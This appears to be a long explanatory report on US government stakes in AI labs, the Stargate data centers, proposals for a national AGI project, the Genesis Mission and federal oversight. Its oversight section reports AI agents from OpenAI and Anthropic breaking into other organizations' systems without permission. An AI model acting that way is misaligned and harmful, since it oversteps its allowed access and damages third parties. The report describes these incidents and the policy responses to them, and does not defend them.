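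Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes this objection to the whole portfolio, telling CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now "has a personal stake in the teams". A fund that owned the same percentage of every leading lab, had no votes and was run by independent managers would have less reason to favor one lab over another. But it would still gain from decisions that helped the whole industry, such as a decision to weaken safety rules.

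DeHaven points out that Congress never approved the government's program of taking stakes in companies. When the government bought shares in banks during the 2008 crisis, Congress had authorized the spending. Without a statute, nobody has settled who votes the shares, when the government must sell them or how it may spend the proceeds. PYMNTS notes that Congress would have to appropriate any money paid into the Treasury before it could be spent, while a separate fund could start a new political fight over who controls it. The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) warns of limitless opportunities for corruption. Democrats have requested documents on several of the stakes, and DeHaven expects them to investigate further once they control Congress in January.

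### Why the scenarios skip ownership

Government shareholding plays almost no part in *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*. Both are about who controls a dangerous technology during a few critical months, and buying shares is a slow and indirect way to get control. A ten percent stake in OpenBrain, the fictional lab in *AI 2027*, would not give the White House the guards, clearances or committee seats that it gets by changing the company's contract.

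The administration discussed stakes in AI companies mostly in terms of money. Trump talked about giving Americans a share of AI's profits, and Bessent and Lutnick disagreed about which fund should hold it. That question matters if AI companies make enormous profits for many years, but much less if superintelligence arrives within a year and threatens everyone's safety, as it does in the scenarios.

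The deals are still relevant to the consent that *AI 2027* takes for granted. OpenBrain accepts new terms because it wants the government's goodwill, whereas Intel's directors were told that refusal would have consequences. In the story, employee protests also stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. Trump wanted to restore a chief executive rather than remove one, and thousands of people had signed a petition for Huang's return. That made it easier for Nvidia's board to agree, so the episode is weak evidence that a president could force out a lab chief who had the support of his staff.

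## Was Stargate a government project?

Stargate is a private data center program that President Trump announced at the White House. The US government owns no part of it and has no publicly known say in which models OpenAI trains there. The government has helped with permits, land, power and trade policy, most of all at one campus in Ohio.

### The announcement

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. The US government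 was not among them, though the government of Abu Dhabi owns MGX.

Trump offered help rather than money, saying he would use emergency declarations to get the project built and make it easy for the companies to generate their own electricity. He also called the project "a resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* (2025). Elon Musk, then a close adviser to Trump, replied on X that the partners didn't have the money.

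### From a company to a brand

More than a year after the announcement, the joint company had no staff and was developing no data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which relays reporting by The Information. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. Financial News (2026) reported that OpenAI then tried to build data centers by itself, but lenders questioned whether it could repay them.

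OpenAI settled for renting data centers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*, long talks about one site ended with SoftBank agreeing to own and develop it, while OpenAI controlled the design and signed a long lease. At most other sites, OpenAI made its deal with Oracle. The commentator M.G. Siegler pointed out that OpenAI used the Stargate name for an expansion with Oracle that SoftBank wasn't financing.

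By April 2026 OpenAI was calling Stargate its own long-term effort to obtain computing power. OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 gigawatts (GW) in the United States. One gigawatt can supply between 750,000 and a million American homes. But the 10 GW were signed contracts, most of them for unfinished data centers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) described Stargate as a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans. The total included 2 GW from Amazon, which wasn't a founding partner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

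### What the companies had built by late 2026

A typical site involves at least three companies. A developer constructs the buildings, Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips, and OpenAI pays to use them. The table relies mainly on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey by a research institute that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. The planned power figures cover the whole site, including cooling.

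| Site | Builder | Chip owner | Planned power | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Operating and nearly complete in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Under construction; no computing power online in July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September 2026 |
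| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | First building partly roofed in March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by February 2026 |
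| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Probably OpenAI | About 10 GW | First 0.8 GW of computing power due in 2028 |

Abilene was the only one of the eight sites known to be running. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were operating by 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts, but Epoch inferred that date from how long an earlier building had taken. Later that month, Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete", according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene.

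Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the promised $500 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects another $53 billion for the second Texas campus. Nobody has published the companies' total spending, so it's unclear whether they have spent even the $100 billion they were supposed to start investing immediately. Oracle raised about $20 billion in November 2026, half in shares and half in debt, and said this completed the funding for its OpenAI contract.

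### The campus on federal land

The federal government gave the most help to the project in Pike County, Ohio. It is leasing part of the site where a government-owned plant enriched uranium for weapons during the Cold War to a company affiliated with SB Energy. In return, SB Energy promised to pay for a faster cleanup of the site and, with the utility AEP Ohio, for $4.2 billion of power lines, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Energy Secretary Chris Wright were "deeply involved" in the project, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*.

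In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity there for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will pay only as parts are completed, according to OpenAI's announcement (2026). The announcement doesn't use the name Stargate, though the campus fits the broad meaning the name has acquired.

Most of the campus is still only planned. The partners plan 9.2 GW of gas-fired power, but the first plant in the approval process would generate about 2 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). OpenAI expects construction to last until 2032.

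### What Washington contributed

| Help | What the government did | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Leased part of the former uranium plant | Pike County campus |
| Permits | Coordinated federal environmental reviews | Pike County campus, and other large data centers that need federal permits |
| Energy | Promoted new gas plants and asked technology companies to supply their own power | Data centers that would otherwise wait for the grid |
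| Tariffs | Exempted chips for US data centers from the 25 percent tariff of January 2026 | All US sites |
| Taxes | Let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year, under a July 2025 law | Whoever buys the equipment |
| Diplomacy | Obtained $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas plants in a trade deal, and backed an AI campus in the United Arab Emirates | Pike County and Stargate UAE |

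The tariff and tax measures help OpenAI's competitors as much as OpenAI. Stargate UAE, unlike the Texas sites, needs export licenses from the Commerce Department for its chips. It is a planned 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 will build and OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate*. OpenAI announced it in May 2025, shortly after Trump visited Abu Dhabi.

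Trump signed his main order on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on 23 July 2025, the same day the AI Action Plan came out. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, among other projects, and their backers must generally have committed at least $500 million. Agencies have to look for ways to shorten environmental reviews, offer suitable federal land, and consider reusing polluted industrial sites. The order also requires the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include grants, loans and loan guarantees.

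The same order revoked one that President Biden had signed a week before he left office. Biden had also wanted private AI data centers on federal land, but on stricter terms that would have given the government leverage over the models developed there. Developers would have had to meet security standards, and the plan included evaluating the models' national-security implications.

Federal help with permits has limits. In June 2026 the Pike County campus entered FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal reviews and publishes a timetable for them. The program doesn't waive environmental laws or bind the states. In July, Ohio's environmental agency reportedly found the campus's application for a water-quality certificate incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species.

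States matter more than the federal government at sites that aren't on federal land. In November 2026, Texas approved 620 gas engines to power the Shackelford campus after a two-month pause in such permits, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who will become governor in January, campaigned on pausing data center permits but says she can't stop projects that already have them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, acknowledged after the midterms that some projects might be delayed, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*.

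Local governments also subsidize the sites. A Pike County (2026) term sheet dated 18 November proposes exempting each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the developer would pay schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings.

### The argument over a federal guarantee

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help pay for AI chips and data centers. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Lenders then charge less interest and lend more, because taxpayers carry part of the risk.

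The idea was immediately unpopular. Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop and that she had chosen the wrong word. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would replace it. He still wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

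OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other public help. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, it proposed extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. A tax credit doesn't leave taxpayers with the debts of a failed company, but it costs the Treasury money even if every project succeeds.

Sacks ruled out rescuing a lab more clearly than he ruled out public finance for the industry. Trump's July order had listed loan guarantees as an option for data centers. On 18 November 2025, less than two weeks after Sacks's statement, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity to match the demand of its data centers.

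At the Pike County campus, Nvidia now carries some of the risk that Friar had wanted the government to carry. If OpenAI stops paying rent or becomes insolvent, SB Energy first looks for another tenant, then for a buyer. If the new lease or sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia covers the difference. Nvidia would pay at most $105 billion, and only for completed buildings in roughly the first half of the campus. OpenAI would have to pay Nvidia back, but might not be able to if it were insolvent. Nvidia had earlier discussed covering the entire campus for about $250 billion, and its shares fell 5 percent after the Journal reported the talks. If the government took the stake in Nvidia that White House officials were discussing in early December 2026, taxpayers would take on a little of this risk.

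### Sponsor, not owner

The case for calling Stargate a national project is that the president announced it, its partners promised to protect national security, and two cabinet secretaries helped to arrange its largest campus. The Energy Department calls Pike County a "public-private partnership", which is fair for the land and power supply, where the department is a landlord and deal-maker, but not for the computing. OpenAI decides what to train, and it changed partners, dropped an expansion at Abilene and changed what "Stargate" refers to without any public sign that it needed the government's permission.

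Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was roughly right about the scale of the data centers. He expected the largest training cluster of about 2026 to cost tens of billions of dollars, use about 1 GW and match a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates Abilene at $31.2 billion and slightly more than a million H100 equivalents. He expected a 10 GW cluster around 2028, but Pike County is due to have its first 0.8 GW then.

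Aschenbrenner also expected private companies to pay for these early clusters, so Stargate's private funding is consistent with his forecast. But he expected The Project to take over by 2027 or 2028. He wanted the United States to burn its own natural gas and cut regulation so that the clusters wouldn't be built in Middle Eastern dictatorships. The Trump administration followed his advice on gas and regulation, but it also backed a cluster in Abu Dhabi, where he feared the local government could steal model weights or seize the chips.

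### What the government could claim in an emergency

The government already has a modest claim on the Pike County campus's electricity. The Energy Department says the campus will reduce its power use or supply the local grid during emergencies and severe weather. The department also has emergency powers over electricity elsewhere, and during a winter storm in January 2026 it authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers. Using these powers to protect the grid could interrupt OpenAI's work for a few hours, but it wouldn't give officials any chips.

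The president's best tool for obtaining computing power would be the Defense Production Act, though there are legal doubts about using it for large allocation orders. Because ownership at Abilene is split, an order for computing time there would go to Oracle rather than OpenAI, and Crusoe might have to keep the building running. The Action Plan recommended agreements giving the Pentagon priority access, but neither the Energy Department nor OpenAI mentioned one when announcing the Pike County project.

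Owning land in Pike County wouldn't give the government the chips, the buildings or OpenAI's models. The government could enforce the lease, and a statute might let it take the property for just compensation. But OpenAI owns the weights and could delete its copies from a data center before handing over the machines. The government would then still need a model to run on them.

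## Is there a national AGI project, and have labs been merged?

As of early December 2026, the US government had no publicly known project to build AGI and had not merged any frontier labs. Stargate is a private venture. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project, is an Energy Department program that uses AI for scientific research. Technology companies have bought other AI companies, but no two frontier labs have merged.

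### What the proposals asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains the best-known official proposal for a national AGI project. Its first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress on China, and congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, all of whom voted for the report. The report defines AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", a much more demanding definition than usual.

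The commissioners suggested that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and direct the defense secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. The Pentagon normally reserves the rating for a few programs such as nuclear missiles, so giving it to everything a data center needs would put AI ahead of most weapons.

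The recommendation didn't settle who would own the finished system or what to do if nobody could control it. Axios (2025) reported three months later that politicians of both parties were eager to outcompete China but planned little regulation of AI. The commission's plan was consistent with those priorities, since it offered companies contracts rather than imposing rules on them. But Congress had not set up the program by early December 2026.

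For their 2025 Gladstone study, Harris and Harris talked to officials from dozens of agencies and concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to lead a national AGI project, because it has expertise in supercomputers, energy and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they interviewed doubted that the government could run such a fast-moving project day to day. They therefore proposed a partnership in which the labs would build the system while the department supervised them and monitored security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

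They also thought the government would struggle to pay for the whole project. They put the big cloud companies' infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending, and expected a secure project to cost significantly more each year. Private investors would keep funding AI capabilities in return for profits from any models the project could safely sell. If the labs merged, the project could divide that revenue according to each lab's value at the time. Congress would pay for security, research on control, and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

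Harris and Harris modeled the chain of command partly on the one for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, but officers could make a few narrow decisions alone when time was short. Overseers would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on executives, and could halt the project after a serious security breach. Meanwhile, secret operations would aim to delay China's program. Harris and Harris thought these operations were necessary because no one could hide such a large data center, so China would speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American project.

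### One project or several?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this rivalry makes a race to superintelligence self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. Both sides would also have less time to learn to control their AI, and the winner's power could undermine democracy at home. The argument is weaker if China's leaders see AGI as merely a useful product, but then the United States would also have less reason to race.

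*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, concludes that if AGI is coming anyway, a single Western project would probably be worse than several, though nobody should be confident about the answer.

A single project would end the race between American labs, in which each is tempted to neglect safety. Regulation could achieve some of this without a merger. Competition also has benefits, since rivals examine each other's models and try to look more responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. If pooling the labs' chips lengthened the American lead, the United States could slow down when AI became most dangerous without falling behind. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large merged organization would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had merged the labs to beat China might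 also find it politically harder to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would protect model weights better against less capable thieves than against China. It also suggests that the government could require strong security at several labs. Some readers replied that officials might be neither able nor willing to do that.

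Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. With several labs, outsiders have the expertise to expose misconduct at any one of them, and each lab has to sell its best models to keep up with the others. A single project could keep its best models for itself. It would also work more closely with the president, and a few people could more easily train an AI to be secretly loyal to them.

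Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms supports this argument, because the company could still rely on its other customers. In a single national project, a researcher with the same objections could protest or resign but couldn't take the model elsewhere.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize AGI development, but her 2025 paper proposes safeguards in case the government does. A board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would have to approve each new training run and any wider permissions for an AI. Staff would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. Both engineers and leaders could order an emergency pause.

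For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an intelligence alert system from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

These safeguards would make a national project safer, but Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Officials can weaken a board much faster than anyone can build a competing lab. As a compromise, a single project could do only the first and most expensive stage of training, and several companies could then finish the models and compete to sell them. Someone would still have to make sure the project didn't use its model for other purposes before handing it over.

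### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

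The department has to connect commercial cloud services, federal scientific data and its laboratories' supercomputers in one platform. Researchers can then train specialized models on the data, for example to predict how a new material will behave. AI agents test ideas and help automate research, and robotic laboratories can carry out some experiments.

Counting from the day Trump signed the order, the main deadlines were:

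| Deadline | Task for the Energy Department |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computers, storage and networks |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on one challenge |
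| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Companies take part by agreement. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that 24 organizations initially signed up, including Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia. OpenAI, Google and xAI also signed. Anthropic's partnership covers energy, life sciences and research productivity. The department must write standard terms on sharing data and models, owning inventions and protecting trade secrets. The order does not require labs to hand over their general models.

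Trump's order provided no money and made the work depend on what Congress appropriated. The department announced more than $320 million in awards in December 2025 and offered another $293 million in March 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics, the December awards seemed to combine new work with programs the department had already planned. The department had opened some of them to applicants in 2024.

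The most visible result so far is the American Science Cloud, which links models, data and computers across the national laboratories. GovCIO, a government technology publication, reported that the first funding round gave 342 organizations access to the cloud, and that the Energy Department and its laboratories led 87 Genesis projects. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reported that the mission's director expected to meet the coming deadlines and unveil a basic version of the full platform in 2026.

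Public statements don't make clear how complete that platform is. In August 2026 the Department of Energy still wrote that the mission "will build" it, but *The Genesis Mission Platform*, also from the department, describes it as already combining computers, experiments and data. Counts of projects and users don't show whether scientists are making more discoveries, and a year is too short to judge a ten-year goal.

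### Does the government control AGI development?

A national AGI project would put the government in charge of the goal, the model weights, the researchers and the compute. The table compares the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission and the frontier labs with that definition.

| Does the state... | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose the goal? | Yes, an atomic bomb | Yes, scientific research | No |
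| hold the weights or other product? | Yes | Not those of the labs' general models; agreements cover jointly developed ones | No, though some copies run on government networks |
| employ the researchers? | Partly, but many worked for contractors | Mostly through the contractors that run the national laboratories | No |
| own the compute or factories? | Yes, the main ones | Partly; it also uses companies' machines | No |

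The question about employment matters least. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, but the government directed the work and owned the results. The Genesis Mission fails the test mainly because of its goal, but also because it leaves the most capable general models with the companies that train them.

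The government could try to redirect the mission toward AGI. A week after the launch, the department's nuclear weapons agency asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security", according to AIP. But the department doesn't have enough compute to match the leading labs. Solstice, a supercomputer it announced with Nvidia and Oracle in 2025, is supposed to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or roughly a quarter of the computing power at OpenAI's Abilene campus.

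A secret AGI project is possible, but it would need enormous amounts of electricity and many researchers whose departure from the labs people would notice. A classified program that used a company's existing model would be easier to hide, but it would still depend on that company.

### How much a national project might cost

In 2009, the Congressional Research Service estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output in its most expensive year. The table applies that share to a 2026 economy of roughly $32 trillion.

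| Spending | Amount in dollars | Share of 2026 US output |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year | About $130 billion | 0.4 percent |
| The two Genesis funding announcements | About $613 million | 0.002 percent |
| Planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | 2.3 percent |

The four companies planned to spend as much every seven and a half hours as the department offered in the two Genesis announcements. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the Genesis figure leaves out existing supercomputers and the laboratories' ordinary budgets, while the companies' figure includes warehouses and data centers abroad. Even so, the companies' spending as a share of the economy is more than five times the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

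In 1942 the government had to pay for the atomic bomb because there was no private market for one. Investors already fund frontier AI, so a national project could leave much of the cost to them, as Harris and Harris propose. But the government would then have to persuade or force those investors to give up control of what they had paid for.

### Mergers without the government

The largest merger involving a frontier lab was SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026, which valued the lab at about $250 billion. Musk already controlled both companies, so the deal didn't reduce the number of competing labs. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open.

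Companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and wait while officials decide whether to challenge it. SpaceX and xAI barely competed. Nvidia and Hugging Face also do different work, but Nvidia could use Hugging Face's platform to favor models that run best on its chips. In January 2025, FTC staff warned that cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic could make it hard for the labs to switch providers and could expose sensitive information, but the agency didn't undo those partnerships.

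A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise a much harder antitrust question, because they sell competing products to the same customers. A president who wanted the merger could press federal officials not to sue, but state attorneys general and injured competitors can bring their own cases. Congress could exempt the merger from antitrust law, but without an exemption, even a supportive administration couldn't guarantee that the deal would survive.

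There is no public record of the Trump administration arranging a merger of frontier labs. TikTok's forced change of ownership in the US took almost two years, even with a statute and a court victory. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required the app's Chinese parent company to sell it or face a US ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The administration then helped arrange a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners, which took over the American business in January 2026. The law depended on foreign control, and that basis wouldn't apply to a merger of American labs.

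### The nationalization debate

Some AI executives took nationalization seriously after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. In Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better for the government to build AGI, though he considered this unlikely on the current path. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to the military, warned that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and refuses to help the military would end up nationalized. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an interviewer in June that he had been warning other executives for six months. Palantir benefits when AI labs cooperate with the Pentagon, so Karp had a commercial interest in giving this warning.

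Wong and Shroff examined the possibility of nationalization in The Atlantic in April. They discussed "soft nationalization", in which the government gains influence through military contracts, board appointments and officials inside the labs. Full nationalization would be harder because the government would have to compensate the owners. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, goes further and argues that nationalization has already begun through equity stakes, procurement and export controls. The list of ways to gain influence is useful, but Kalash uses "nationalization" too broadly. Governments buy from weapons makers and control their exports without nationalizing them.

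People on the left mostly argue for nationalization on grounds of fairness and public safety. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies built AI from humanity's collective work, and that any public bailout should come with public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. Aschenbrenner made a similar comparison, but his main concern was the race against China.

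David Sacks wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could bring Chinese-style social control to the United States, according to Crooks and Liars' *Trump 'Blindsided' AI Companies With Bizarre Plan To Take Ownership* (2026). Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution produces similar calls for central control. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected even to partial government ownership, warning that foreign customers would distrust an American lab as Washington distrusts the Chinese company Huawei (quoted in Buntz, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, 2026).

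The administration has not proposed nationalizing the labs, and some government officials oppose even its idea of taking minority stakes in them. In September Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, said he hoped the government wouldn't take stakes in AI companies. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He had no objection to the Pentagon setting terms for its suppliers, which would still leave officials with considerable power over the labs.

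In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects more government control, whether or not anyone calls it nationalization, because states rarely leave powerful weapons in private hands. He thinks some of the security concerns are justified but fears that control will go to intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, so he wants security measures that spread some of the power.

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright would cost about $1.8 trillion, based on OpenAI's March 2026 valuation and the $965 billion valuation that Crooks and Liars reported for Anthropic in June. That is roughly what the federal government spends in a year on everything that needs annual approval from Congress. The price would probably be higher if investors believed one of the labs was close to superintelligence.

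Nationalizing the labs would cost much less after a crash. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose doing so if one happens. They argue that both labs began as alternatives to corporate AI but became corporations that protect investors' interests instead of the public's. If investors abandoned the labs, the government could buy them cheaply and save their research. It would also have to pay for their chips and electricity, and that money would be hard to find just after private investors had decided that the labs weren't worth it.

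## Who in government oversees the labs?

No federal body has general authority over the frontier labs. In autumn 2026 President Trump got six companies to promise to set up their own controls and auditors, and he created a task force to follow their progress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and Congress can investigate the labs under existing law, but none of them approves what a lab trains or releases.

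### Escaped agents and calls to slow down

OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its development of new models, partly because people might lose control of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports. Trump blamed "negative forces" for these worries and called warnings about AI a hoax. But on 29 September he hosted the companies' leaders at the White House to sign a safety agreement.

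### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, did not sign. The text nonetheless applies its standards to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

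1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
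4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Public companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. Congress made that system compulsory in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a separate oversight board inspects the auditors. The accord copies the structure without the penalties or the inspectors. Financial auditors can also rely on detailed accounting standards, but there is no agreed way to test whether a lab's controls would catch a misbehaving model. The signatories promised to meet regularly to work out such standards.

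Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to the accord's text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

A company could still face legal trouble for ignoring the accord. Arnold & Porter points out that regulators might treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if a public company misled investors about its compliance. Agencies and customers could write the four layers into their contracts. Courts might also treat the layers as the standard of care, even for companies that didn't sign. If a lab's model broke into a hospital's network, for example, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the lab had no outside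 auditor when its competitors had promised to hire one.

### Deadlines for the companies

The accord set no dates for its four layers. Officials met representatives of all six companies on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines, according to a White House statement summarized in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls.

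The board committees have the least firm deadline, because each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month before that meeting, which is long enough to describe a lab's controls but probably not to test them thoroughly.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Two labs had already offered outsiders closer access than the accord requires. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside the labs and committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

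An auditor usually examines records and runs tests at set times. An embedded evaluator could watch experiments as they happen and talk to the researchers running them, so a lab would find it harder to overlook or hide a problem with a model it never planned to release. But a lab that invites evaluators in can restrict what they see or ask them to leave, so evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to criticize the lab in public. A law could address both problems by giving evaluators a right of access and a duty to report serious dangers to the government.

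### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC during Trump's first term. The other leaders Trump named were FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News.

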